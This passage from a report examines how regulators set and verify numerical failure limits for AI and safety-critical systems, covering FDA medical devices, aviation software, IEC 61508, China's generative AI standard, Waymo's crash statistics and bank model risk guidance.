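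*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) reports a search for registered trials of every AI device the FDA had authorised up to December 2025. The search found trials for 34 devices. Three of these trials had a primary endpoint that directly reflects patients' health, such as death or serious illness. The search relied on links in the FDA's summaries, so it may have missed trials that the summaries don't mention.

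The title of Abulibdeh and colleagues' paper also makes the evidence sound worse than it is for setting an error budget. They consider it a weakness that most of the 34 trials measured diagnostic accuracy or another indirect endpoint, and it is one for a hospital that wants to know whether fewer patients die. But a hospital needs an accuracy study to learn how often a sorter misses urgent referrals, because a trial that counted only deaths would not measure this.

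All these audits rely on public documents, and FDA reviewers may have seen data that the summaries omit. The audits are therefore better evidence of what a buyer can learn about a device than of what its maker tested. A hospital is in much the same position whether the maker didn't run a test or didn't publish the result, because either way it can't compare the device's failure rate with the highest rate it can accept.

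### Validation and recalls

AI devices without reported clinical validation have been more likely to be recalled, which suggests that the missing evidence is more than a paperwork problem. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database. Sixty had been recalled at least once, and 43% of the recall events came within a year of clearance. After adjustment for type of company, year of clearance and medical specialty, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

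It does not account for whether a product includes hardware, which may matter a great deal. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed Windecker and colleagues' 903 devices over time. Makers had recalled 12.1% of the products that combined software with a physical device, but only 2.1% of the software-only products. Scanners get recalled for hardware faults such as faulty locks and leaking grease. If their makers are also less likely to report a clinical study of the AI component, recalls will be more common among products without a reported study, even if the AI works perfectly.

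Ren and colleagues' results suggest that such factors explain part of the association. In the raw counts, makers had recalled 7.2% of devices whose documents did not specify whether there was a clinical study, compared with 2.6% of devices with a clinical study. Once the model included hardware and other characteristics, the hazard ratio (the relative rate of recall over time) was 1.39. Its 95% credible interval, from 0.84 to 3.52, includes 1, so the data are compatible with no difference in recall rates.

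They don't rule out a substantial effect either. The statistical method shrinks weak associations towards zero by design. The model also adjusts for problems that users and makers reported after sale. If poor validation leads to more of these problems, which then lead to recalls, the adjustment hides part of its harm.

The two studies give some reason to be wary of devices without published validation, but they don't show that more testing would have prevented the recalls. They also don't independently confirm each other, since both draw on the same FDA list.

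Recalls are also a poor substitute for failure rates. Makers usually recall a device when somebody notices a defect, and people notice more defects in products that sell widely. Nobody has a reason to recall a program for missing 13% of patients if its label states that rate. Lee and colleagues suggest that the FDA could issue temporary clearances that lapse unless the maker supplies confirming data, which would be direct evidence of performance.

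### Generative AI

Generative AI, which produces open-ended output such as text, makes it harder to define a failure and choose test cases. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes an August 2026 discussion paper in which the agency asked for advice. The agency stresses that the paper is not guidance and doesn't set out what evidence the FDA will expect.

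It is unclear whether the FDA has authorised a device with generative AI yet. The US health department told the trade publication MedTech Dive that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI but none with generative AI. However, Innolitics points to UpDoc, a language-model product that the FDA cleared in December 2025. The department and Innolitics may define generative AI differently. Innolitics says UpDoc's model handles the conversation while a fixed protocol operates underneath.

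The discussion paper bases its approach on how medicine examines doctors, who are not tested on every possible patient, because a chatbot cannot be tested on every possible question. The maker would first run the finished product through a set of benchmarks that check, for example, whether it recognises emergencies, calculates doses correctly, gives stable answers on repeated runs and works equally well for people with different dialects. The maker would fix its methods and acceptance criteria in advance. Adjudicators, including any that are language models, would have to be independent of both the maker and the developer of the underlying model.

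The maker would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. It could use past patient records, trained actors, clinicians' judgements of real cases or a prospective study. It could also use shadow deployment, in which the system processes real cases but staff don't see its output. Shadow deployment would suit the hospital's sorter well, because in one month the sorter would process nearly 17,000 referrals in the hospital's real case mix without putting any patient at risk.

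The paper does not settle how good the results must be. Covington, a law firm, notes that the paper does not link levels of risk to levels of scrutiny. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, would first address the more basic question of how makers should derive acceptance criteria for a product whose output varies. The FDA asks for advice on sample sizes. For questions with no single correct answer, it suggests comparing the device with a panel of clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". The second option has the same drawback as 510(k), because a device that matches a typical clinician may still fail more often than a hospital can accept.

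The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) opposes broad claims of "competency" and asks for tests of specific tasks under defined conditions of use. The Chamber is an industry lobby, but its advice is statistically sound, since a failure rate is only meaningful for a stated task and case mix. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers want developers to be responsible for safety and performance because they are best placed to evaluate their own tools. Developers know their models best, but they can't know each hospital's case mix unless the hospital shares its data. The FDA is also considering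 whether independent third parties could maintain test datasets and run some of the assessments, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

Perhaps the most important proposal is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, whose clients would save money, strongly supports this. It argues that a study before sale covers one version of a product in one population, whereas monitoring can catch failures nobody predicted. Some critics of current practice also want more monitoring. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards are "still looser than they should be".

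The statistical argument for the trade is good, because a hospital handles far more cases in a year than most makers test before sale. But monitoring only works if somebody finds the failures, and an urgent referral wrongly sorted as routine looks like any other routine referral. Suppose the sorter's true failure rate is 5 per 1,000, five times the limit. It will miss about 83 urgent patients in its first month. If clinicians reread a random 500 referrals that month, they can expect to find two or three of those failures, with about a one in twelve chance of finding none. Patients would face the extra uncertainty while the evidence accumulated, so the trade is only reasonable if the early tests have already ruled out a failure rate that high. Even then, the FDA may not agree to it. Its existing guidance already lets data collected after sale settle some questions about effectiveness, but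 in Lenz's experience the agency has been reluctant to rely on this.

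## Which regulators set a numerical limit, and how is it shown to be met?

Aviation and the process industries have had numerical limits on failure for decades, and a Chinese standard for generative AI has pass marks and minimum sample sizes. The EU AI Act contains no failure limit, and the FDA has no general pass mark for AI devices. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) states that "no major framework has yet specified" what acceptable risk means in measurable terms, or how to verify it, which is mostly right about general AI laws. Regulators set numerical limits much more often than they require a test that counts a program's failures and shows that its true failure rate is below the limit.

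### Where one in a billion comes from

A catastrophic failure condition on an airliner, one that would normally kill most of the people on board, may occur on average no more than once per billion flight hours. Regulators derived this figure from accident records. Airliners had been having roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them. For new designs, regulators therefore set a goal of less than one accident per ten million hours for all systems together. As the International Federation of Airworthiness explains, they then assumed that a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, and gave each one a hundredth of the total:

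1 per 10 million hours ÷ 100 = 1 per billion hours.

The European guidance, as the training company Sassofia (2024) restates it, describes the number 100 as arbitrary. Without an assumption of this kind, engineers could not tell whether a design met the goal until they had analysed every system on the aircraft together.

According to Sassofia, the guidance describes "extremely improbable" failures as those not expected to occur during the entire operational life of all aircraft of one type. This roughly holds for a single failure condition. If a manufacturer sells 5,000 aircraft and each flies 60,000 hours, the fleet flies 300 million hours, and a condition exactly at its limit would occur 0.3 times on average. But if all 100 conditions were at their limits, the same fleet would have about 30 catastrophic accidents. The limit therefore applies to each failure condition, and the risk for the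 whole aircraft also depends on how many conditions there are.

For each function, a manufacturer works out what would happen if it failed, and the severity determines both that function's limit and the level of care its software needs. The last column gives the number of objectives for each level in DO-178C, the aviation industry's software guidance.

| Effect of the failure | Limit per flight hour | Software level | Objectives in DO-178C |
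|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 (for reference only) | D | 26 |

*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) illustrates this step with an automated landing. An erroneous pitch angle could crash the aircraft, so it is allowed to occur at most once per billion approaches. The machine learning model that detects the runway is allowed to miss it once per 10,000 approaches. This limit is much looser because the model doesn't operate the controls and conventional systems monitor its output. The figures are illustrative, but designers in other fields can also give a less trustworthy component a looser limit by building protection around it.

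### Why nobody counts software failures

For hardware, engineers show that a limit is met mostly by calculation. Suppose that a flight computer breaks down once in 100,000 hours, which is often enough for its maker to measure. If an aircraft has two of them and needs only one, the chance that both break down in the same hour is

1/100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1 in 10 billion,

as long as the breakdowns are independent. *AMJ 25.1309*, an older European guidance text, lists redundancy among several principles of fail-safe design, and notes that one principle alone is seldom adequate.

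This calculation doesn't work for a mistake in a program, because two computers running the same program will both fail when they receive the input that triggers it. Measuring the failure rate directly is also impractical, because testers would need about three billion flight hours without a failure to show that the rate is below one in a billion per hour. Regulators therefore accept software based on how its developers wrote and checked it.

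Under DO-178C, developers must trace each requirement to the code that implements it, the tests of that code and their results. This shows that the code fulfils every requirement and contains nothing unnecessary. At level A, tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, if the landing gear may retract only when both the aircraft is airborne and the pilot has moved the lever, one test must vary only the first condition and another only the second.

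Meeting all 71 objectives does not establish a failure rate for a program, and DO-178C expressly rules out treating a software level as one. The safety calculation for an aircraft therefore includes failure probabilities for its pumps and sensors but not for its software.

Levy and Perl offer aviation as proof that complex systems can have verifiable numerical thresholds. Aviation shows that a regulator can set such thresholds, but for software the regulator verifies the development process and infers that the threshold is met. Levy and Perl note that no recorded commercial crash has been due to a failure in software certified under DO-178. That record is remarkable, though it depends on what counts as a software failure. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, a program repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor gave false readings. The program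 did what its requirements specified. Boeing's hazard analysis had rated an unintended activation as less than catastrophic, so the mistake lay in the requirements and the severity rating, and tracing code to requirements would not have found it.

### Machine learning in the cockpit

Machine learning removes much of what makes process evidence convincing in aviation. As Durand and colleagues explain, developers train a neural network's millions of parameters on example data rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and nobody can trace one parameter to one requirement. The intermediate layers are also hard to interpret. Test coverage means little too, because the code that runs a neural network can be little more than repeated multiplication and addition. A few photographs of a runway may execute every line and reveal almost nothing about how the network handles fog.

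EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, wants to keep the process approach and extend it to data. It developed this idea, called learning assurance, with Daedalean, a company that works on machine vision for aircraft. Aerospace engineers usually draw development as a V, from requirements down to code and back up through tests, but EASA and Daedalean drew it as a W. In the first half, developers train a model and verify it repeatedly until it performs well enough. In the second half, they implement the finished model on the aircraft's computer and verify it in the traditional way. An applicant must also show that its datasets are correct and complete enough for the conditions in which the aircraft will fly.

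EASA has published guidance for AI that assists a human crew or works alongside one, and in November 2025 it proposed formal specifications on AI trustworthiness that build on this work. Its roadmap puts full autonomy no earlier than 2035. SAE International and EUROCAE, an American and a European body that write aviation standards, have a joint group working on the same problem. The group's document, ARP6983 (SAE) or ED-324 (EUROCAE), is also a process standard and covers models that stop learning before they enter service.

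Neither project makes failure rates unnecessary. According to Durand and colleagues, EASA regards an estimate of a model's failure probability as necessary but not sufficient. Durand and colleagues would give that estimate more weight. They would treat the model as a black box, much as engineers treat a piece of hardware, and test it on a certification dataset its developers have never seen. The dataset would represent weather conditions, runways and times of day in the proportions expected in service, with rare cases weighted by how often they occur.

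This is close to what the hospital needs for its referral sorter, and it is practical for the same reason. If the runway detector's limit is one failure per 10,000 approaches, about 30,000 approaches without a failure are enough to show with 95% confidence that the detector meets it. EASA's caution is still sensible, because the estimate depends on how well the dataset matches real flight conditions.

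### Safety integrity levels

Factories and chemical plants have a similar arrangement under IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, such as a shutdown system that closes a valve when the pressure in a reactor gets too high. The standard defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a band of allowed failure rates. For a system that has to act at most once a year, the band covers the probability that it fails dangerously when needed. For one that acts more often or continuously, the band covers the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

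| Level | Dangerous failures per demand (rare use) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous use) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

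Suppose the pressure in a reactor gets too high once every ten years, and an explosion is tolerable at most once every 10,000 years. The shutdown system can then be allowed to fail at most once per 1,000 demands, which is the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3.

The hospital's limit is also one failure per 1,000 cases, but that does not make the sorter SIL 2. The sorter handles 200,000 referrals a year, so the hourly scale applies. The limit allows 200 failures a year, or about 0.023 per hour, which is more than 2,000 times the highest rate in the SIL 1 band. The hospital can tolerate this because a missed referral is usually less deadly than an explosion and somebody may still catch it. An hourly rate suits machines that protect people continuously, but it is a poor unit for a system that makes separate decisions about individual patients.

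The standard treats software much as aviation does. Engineers calculate the rate of random hardware failures and compare it with the band. For software, they follow tables of recommended techniques, which get stricter as the level rises. One entry, the use of artificial intelligence to correct faults, is "not recommended" from SIL 2 upward. For many years the standard has also included a statistical option, described in an informative annex, by which software that already has a long record of use without failure could qualify at 95% or 99% confidence. ISO 26262, the carmakers' version of IEC 61508, also treats hardware and software differently. At its strictest level, one of its targets for random hardware failures is a rate of one per 100 million hours, but it has no equivalent figure for software.

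### China's pass marks

China has a standard that counts the failures of AI itself, *Cybersecurity Technology* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025). It took effect on 1 November 2025 and covers generative AI services for the public, particularly those that can influence public opinion. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek helped draft it. The standard is the clearest exception to Levy and Perl's claim. Their account of Chinese regulation covers three sets of rules from 2022 and 2023 but not this standard.

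Its main requirement is that at least 90% of a model's sampled output be free of 31 listed risks. These include incitement to subvert state power, discrimination, breaches of privacy and, for services such as medical information, grossly inaccurate content. Under the test described in an appendix, the provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions and updates it at least monthly. The bank must contain at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks concerning political values, other banned content and discrimination, and at least 20 on each of the others. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions at random and have people judge the model's answers. They also run an automated check on the answers to at least 1,000 questions. At least 90% of the answers must pass in each case.

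Separate question banks, with at least 500 questions each, test whether the model refuses what it should refuse and answers what it should answer, so a provider can't pass with a model that refuses everything. Training data must also meet a pass mark. The table shows what each check proves if a provider uses the smallest permitted sample and only just passes.

| What testers check | Smallest sample | Pass mark | Failures allowed | 95% upper confidence bound after a bare pass |
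|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of listed risks | 1,000 | At least 90% | 100 | 11.7% |
| Refusal of questions it should refuse | 300 | At least 95% | 15 | 7.6% |
| Refusal of questions it should answer | 300 | At most 5% | 15 | 7.6% |
| Training data free of listed risks (manual check) | 4,000 | At least 96% | 160 | 4.5% |

In every row, the bound is above the limit that the pass mark suggests. A model whose true failure rate on such questions is 10% would pass a single check of 1,000 slightly more than half the time. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10%, the standard could allow at most 84 failures in 1,000. Instead, the standard compares the observed rate directly with the limit and makes no allowance for chance. The sensitivity goal in the IDx-DR trial seems to have been applied the same way.

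The bounds also assume that the questions are a random sample of the questions that matter, but the provider writes them to provoke harmful answers. Ordinary users will therefore probably see a failure rate much lower than 10%. But a provider that writes easy questions will make its system look safer than it is. The minimum quotas add up to only 1,130 questions, which leaves the provider free to choose the subjects of the other 870.

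An average over 31 risks can also hide a complete failure on some of them. If a risk has 50 questions in a bank of 2,000, about 25 will appear in a sample of 1,000. A model could give a harmful answer to every question about terrorism, ethnic hatred and violence, around 75 in all, and still pass if it did well on the rest. A separate pass mark for each risk would prevent this, but 25 questions per risk are only enough to detect large problems.

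The numbers also have limited legal force. The main text states the 90% figure in mandatory wording, but the sample sizes and refusal rates are in an appendix marked "for reference". The "T" in GB/T 45654-2025 marks it as a recommended standard, although the authorities can use it when providers file their services for registration. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published the English translation, considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the competition between Chinese developers. Still, the standard shows that a government can publish a failure limit, a sample size and a sampling method for generative AI. Lowering the number of allowed failures would be enough to make the limit statistically sound.

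### Safety cases for driverless vehicles

Regulators of driverless vehicles rely mainly on safety cases. A safety case states a claim, gives an argument for it and supports the argument with evidence. Large claims usually rest on smaller ones, so the claims form a tree.

Suppose a company claims that its cars are acceptably safe on freeways, and supports this with smaller claims, one of which is that the cars stay out of lanes closed for construction. It might argue that the cars recognise cones and warning signs early enough to change lanes, and that they stop and contact remote staff when they are unsure. As evidence, the company presents a test in which its cars encountered 3,000 closures and entered one. The 95% upper confidence bound is about 1.6 entries per 1,000 closures, below the limit of 2 per 1,000 that the company had set. A reviewer can question any part of this. For example,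 the test closures may have been tidier than real ones, or the remote staff may answer too slowly.

The company could also write the same safety case with no numbers, because most rules leave that choice open:

- UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case and lists a great many topics for it to address. It is voluntary and sets no pass mark for performance.
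- The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It leaves the details of the evidence to later regulations, and the government has planned to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027. The Law Commissions, whose work led to the Act, recommended that applicants submit a safety case.
- The UN forum that writes international vehicle regulations planned to vote in June 2026 on a regulation for automated driving systems. The draft requires a safety case and an audited safety management system.
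- California requires a "structured safety case" under rules that it adopted in April 2026, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The maker of a car must also complete 50,000 miles of testing in each phase before it can move on to the next.

California's mileage requirement is numerical, but it doesn't limit how often a car can fail. If a car completed 50,000 miles without an injury crash, the 95% upper confidence bound would be about 60 such crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the cities where the robotaxi company Waymo operates have fewer than four per million miles. The requirement can catch a car that crashes very often, but it can't show that a car is as safe as a human driver, so the safety case has to provide that evidence.

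The EU comes closest to a numerical limit for driverless vehicles. A footnote in its 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles gives one death per ten million hours of operation as an indicative criterion. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that there is no unreasonable risk. The suggested rate would be hard to demonstrate even from the driving record of a very large fleet. Waymo's cars had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. At an average of 15 miles an hour, that is 18 million hours. If nobody had died in a crash in that time, the upper confidence bound would still be about 1.7 deaths per ten million hours.

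In All About Industries, Ricardo Camacho, a product director at the software vendor Parasoft, writes that safety cannot be reduced to a single metric under ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles. He says developers need evidence from requirements, datasets, tests, runtime safeguards and monitoring. His example is a pedestrian detector that is 99.9% accurate but still makes hundreds of errors, and he argues that what matters is the story behind the remaining 0.1%. He is right that the kind of error matters, because missing a child in the road is much worse than briefly mistaking a bin for a person. But developers still need to measure the error rate, because they can understand exactly why a detector misses children in the dark without knowing how often it does.

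### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo publishes more about its failure rate than any regulator requires. It compares its cars' crashes on surface streets, meaning all roads except freeways, with those of human drivers in the same areas. Waymo reports these rates per million miles through June 2026:

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
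| Crash in which any vehicle's airbag deployed | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Companies must report even trivial contacts to the federal government, while human drivers often report nothing. Waymo therefore focuses its comparison on crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags, whoever was at fault. Its benchmark uses police reports on passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also assumes that human drivers fail to report 32% of injury crashes.

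That last assumption makes the human record look worse, but without it Waymo's injury crash rate would still be 74% below the benchmark, which would be about 2.6 per million miles. The result for serious crashes is also robust, even though it is based on only about three Waymo crashes. The 95% upper confidence bound for three crashes in 271 million miles is roughly 0.03 per million miles, about a seventh of the benchmark.

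An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers, examined about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes, than human drivers had. The researchers had to judge which crashes a reasonable person would have reported, and only 64 of Waymo's driverless crashes qualified. The results varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

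Waymo is the only company that voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, so IIHS could not calculate crash rates for its competitors. The federal government requires these companies to report crashes but not mileage, although California's April 2026 rules do require mileage data. IIHS president David Harkey thinks the federal data aren't good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars.

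Waymo's figures have other limits. They don't adjust for the time of day. The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a lower rate doesn't show that the cars are safer than a sober, attentive person. The figures don't include a separate result for deaths because Waymo hasn't yet driven enough miles for a meaningful comparison. The benefit also varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear crashes, which now make up about half of all their injury crashes.

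The figures also combine many versions of the software. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) quotes MIT researcher Bryan Reimer, who considers it difficult to draw firm conclusions from old miles when the cars and their software keep changing. Waymo answers that most of its miles are recent, and that splitting them up would make the statistics less precise. Both points are correct, and together they make it hard to certify a particular release. In its first five million miles, a new version of average safety would have three or four injury crashes, while one that was twice as dangerous would have about seven. But the average version would also have seven or more by chance about one time in twenty.

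Waymo decides whether its cars are safe enough before each release, through its own approval process and safety case. It uses these crash data only afterwards, to check whether that process works. This separation is reasonable, but the check covers only the kinds of failure recorded in the crash data.

### A failure that the average hid

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident, a Waymo car appeared to try to get around Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from operating or testing driverless cars on freeways. A department spokesperson, quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), said there was an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering areas with construction workers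 present.

The DMV had already imposed restrictions after similar incidents in May, and Waymo had made corrections. Waymo had also paused freeway rides nationwide and started resuming them in late July, Sataua reports. After the November order, it paused them nationwide again. Waymo says the recent incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

This is consistent with Waymo's crash statistics, which could not have revealed the problem. They cover surface streets, and the cars were on a freeway. They also count only crashes, so a car that drives past a crew of workers without hitting anyone adds miles but no crashes. If Waymo had included its freeway miles, the incidents would have very slightly lowered its average crash rate.

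Driverless cars' mistakes are also more likely to cluster than human drivers' mistakes. When one person misreads a row of cones, the next driver will probably read it correctly, but Waymo's cars run the same software, so a closure that confuses one is likely to confuse the next. Three of them entered this closure. The average failure rate can be low even if several cars fail at one place on one night and endanger the people working there.

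The DMV restricted the cars on one type of road and left Waymo's city service running. This is a sensible response to a failure that occurs in a known setting, and the state's April rules specifically allow restrictions by location, speed, weather or fleet size. The department will lift the ban when Waymo demonstrates that it has corrected the problem. To judge this, it would help to know how many closures the cars pass correctly as well as how many they enter. Waymo and the DMV could test the cars against a limit of two entries per 1,000 closures, as in the invented safety case, but the DMV might reasonably insist on a far stricter limit because workers stand behind the cones.

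## What do internal compliance functions and outside auditors ask for?

Waymo uses its own approval process to decide whether a new version of its software is safe enough to release. Many other organisations that use AI also rely on internal approval, and outside medicine and transport it is often the only approval a system gets. Banks have had the most practice, because they have used statistical models to grant loans for decades. A model that underestimates defaults costs them money, so they routinely compare a model's predictions with what happened. Their regulators encourage this comparison but mostly let each bank decide how much error to accept.

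### What replaced SR 11-7

From 2011, the main American text on model risk was the Federal Reserve's guidance letter SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced it with the Federal Reserve's SR 26-2, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. They use "model risk" to mean the financial harm that models can cause, for instance when a bank makes loans based on wrong estimates.

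The new guidance is shorter and looser. SR 11-7 called for a review of every model at least once a year, whereas SR 26-2 lets the timing vary with the model. The regulators expect the new guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) confirms that examiners will not criticise even those banks merely for departing from it. They can still act if a bank manages its models so badly that it breaks the law or becomes unsafe.

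The guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) because the regulators consider both too new and too changeable. It covers a conventional machine-learning model that estimates an applicant's chance of default, but not a language model that reads the application and drafts the decision. The bank has to work out suitable controls for the language model from its general risk policies.

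Seven months later, one of the three regulators filled part of this gap. OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework for examiners who review banks' use of generative and agentic AI. (An executive order made "super intelligence" the federal government's term for artificial intelligence, so it includes ordinary chatbots.) In the framework, OCC (2026) advises examiners to consider what would happen if a system failed rather than how sophisticated it is. A simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Aviation regulators also start from the severity of a failure, but unlike the OCC, they attach a number to each level of severity.

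Nearly all of the framework describes what a bank "may" do. It creates no enforceable standards or new expectations, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Its passage on monitoring is still useful because it recommends tracking rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. Without this kind of monitoring, Waymo's crash averages did not reveal the problem with construction closures.

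Most American banks are far below the $30 billion mark. State agencies supervise about 79% of the country's banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). In September 2026, the agencies' umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use when they inspect a bank's AI.

### One model's way through a bank

Suppose a bank wants to use a machine-learning model to estimate how likely personal loan applicants are to default. Under SR 26-2, the approval process would look roughly like this.

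The bank first enters the model in its inventory, a list of all the models it uses or is developing. An entry should include enough information, such as the model's purpose, data and known limitations, for others to understand the risks. The inventory also helps the bank find risks that several models share. If the loan model and the fraud model rely on the same income data, an error in those data will affect both.

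The next item is the model's risk tier. Regulators judge a model's materiality by its exposure, meaning how much business depends on it, and by what the bank uses it for. A model that decides on $2 billion of loans is clearly material, while one that chooses which customers receive a leaflet probably isn't. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) explains that a bank can limit its oversight of an immaterial, low-risk model to identifying it and monitoring its performance. The bank assigns the tier itself, so it can save a good deal of work by rating a model too low.

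The developers then test the model on loans that were not used to train it. They might train it on loans from 2021 to 2023 and test it on loans from 2024. This is a harder test than holding back a random tenth of the older loans, because the economy may have changed by 2024.

After that, people who did not build the model look for faults in it, which the regulators call effective challenge. These people need expertise, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to get changes made. Under SR 11-7, effective challenge also depended on their incentives, according to Orrick, but the new definition does not mention incentives. The validators may well be colleagues of the developers, which would make validation a first-party assessment in ISO/IEC's terms, however rigorous it is.

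Validators examine whether the model's design makes sense, and they may find problems that no test score would reveal. For example, the training data may include only people the bank has lent to, so the model has learned nothing about the kind of applicant the bank used to refuse. If a supplier built the model, the validators may not be able to see its code or data, but they are still supposed to learn what they can about its design and check its results. A hospital would have to do much the same with a referral sorter it had bought.

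A bank normally validates a model before first using it. If the business need is urgent, the bank can use the model before validation, but it should then give more weight to the model's limitations and consider restricting its use. It might, for example, let the model decide only on loans under $5,000 and send larger applications to a human underwriter. A restriction can also remain after approval. Using the personal-loan model for small businesses would be a new use, which the bank should analyse separately.

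The American guidance calls for clear roles and accountability but leaves the rest, including who signs, to the bank's policies. Internal auditors later check whether the whole process works, without repeating the validation.

Once the model is in use, the bank monitors it. If its estimates of default risk become too low, the bank can retrain it or apply an overlay, which is a manual adjustment to the output. A crude overlay would multiply every estimate by 1.3 until a new version is ready.

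### Comparing predictions with outcomes

The most valuable step for the purposes of an error budget is outcomes analysis, in which the bank compares the model's output with what borrowers actually did. Suppose that the model gave 10,000 borrowers a 2% chance of default each. The bank should expect 200 defaults. If it sees 260, the model is almost certainly too optimistic, because chance alone would rarely take the number above 230. (This assumes that borrowers default independently. In a recession they don't, and the count can then vary much more.)

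Now suppose a small branch made 500 of these loans. The model predicts 10 defaults, and 13 occur. The excess is again 30%, but even if the model were perfectly accurate, 13 or more defaults would occur about one time in five. A rule to investigate whenever defaults exceed the prediction by 25% would treat the two cases alike, although the evidence that the model is wrong is strong in the first case and weak in the second.

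SR 26-2 gives neither kind of rule. It suggests that a bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or redevelop a model that shows "persistent deviations outside of the banking organization's established performance thresholds". The bank sets those thresholds, and the guidance does not require it to take sample size into account.

A good match between predictions and outcomes also doesn't establish a failure rate. If 2% of borrowers default, a model that gives everyone a 2% chance of default will match the total perfectly but be useless for deciding whom to refuse. Banks therefore also have to check how well a model separates borrowers who default from those who repay.

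Some errors never appear in the data. The bank finds out within a year or two if it wrongly approved a loan, but it doesn't find out if it wrongly refused one, because the applicant goes elsewhere. The hospital's missed urgent cases are hidden in the same way, so the bank's method will only work there if clinicians reread a random sample of the referrals marked routine.

### The British rules, and one tolerance that regulators set

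Britain's equivalent is *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23), published in 2023 by the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. It took effect in May 2024 and applies to banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold.

KYE Protocol's *PRA SS1/23*, a software vendor's summary of the PRA's guidance, lists five principles: identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures that limit the harm from a model's weaknesses. The main difference from the American guidance is that a named senior manager must answer for the bank's whole framework. The PRA's guidance explicitly covers AI models. Its definition of a model allows for qualitative output, so it can include language models, whereas the American definition covers only methods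 that produce quantitative estimates.

British supervision has tightened while American supervision has loosened. Lagan explains in *Stress-testing models face greater scrutiny under SS1/23* that in April 2026 the PRA decided these banks must also assess the models they use in stress tests against SS1/23. Lagan considers this a real change in standards, though it got little attention. The two countries still take the same approach to numerical tolerances. The PRA expects banks to monitor models against thresholds for acceptable performance, which the banks choose themselves.

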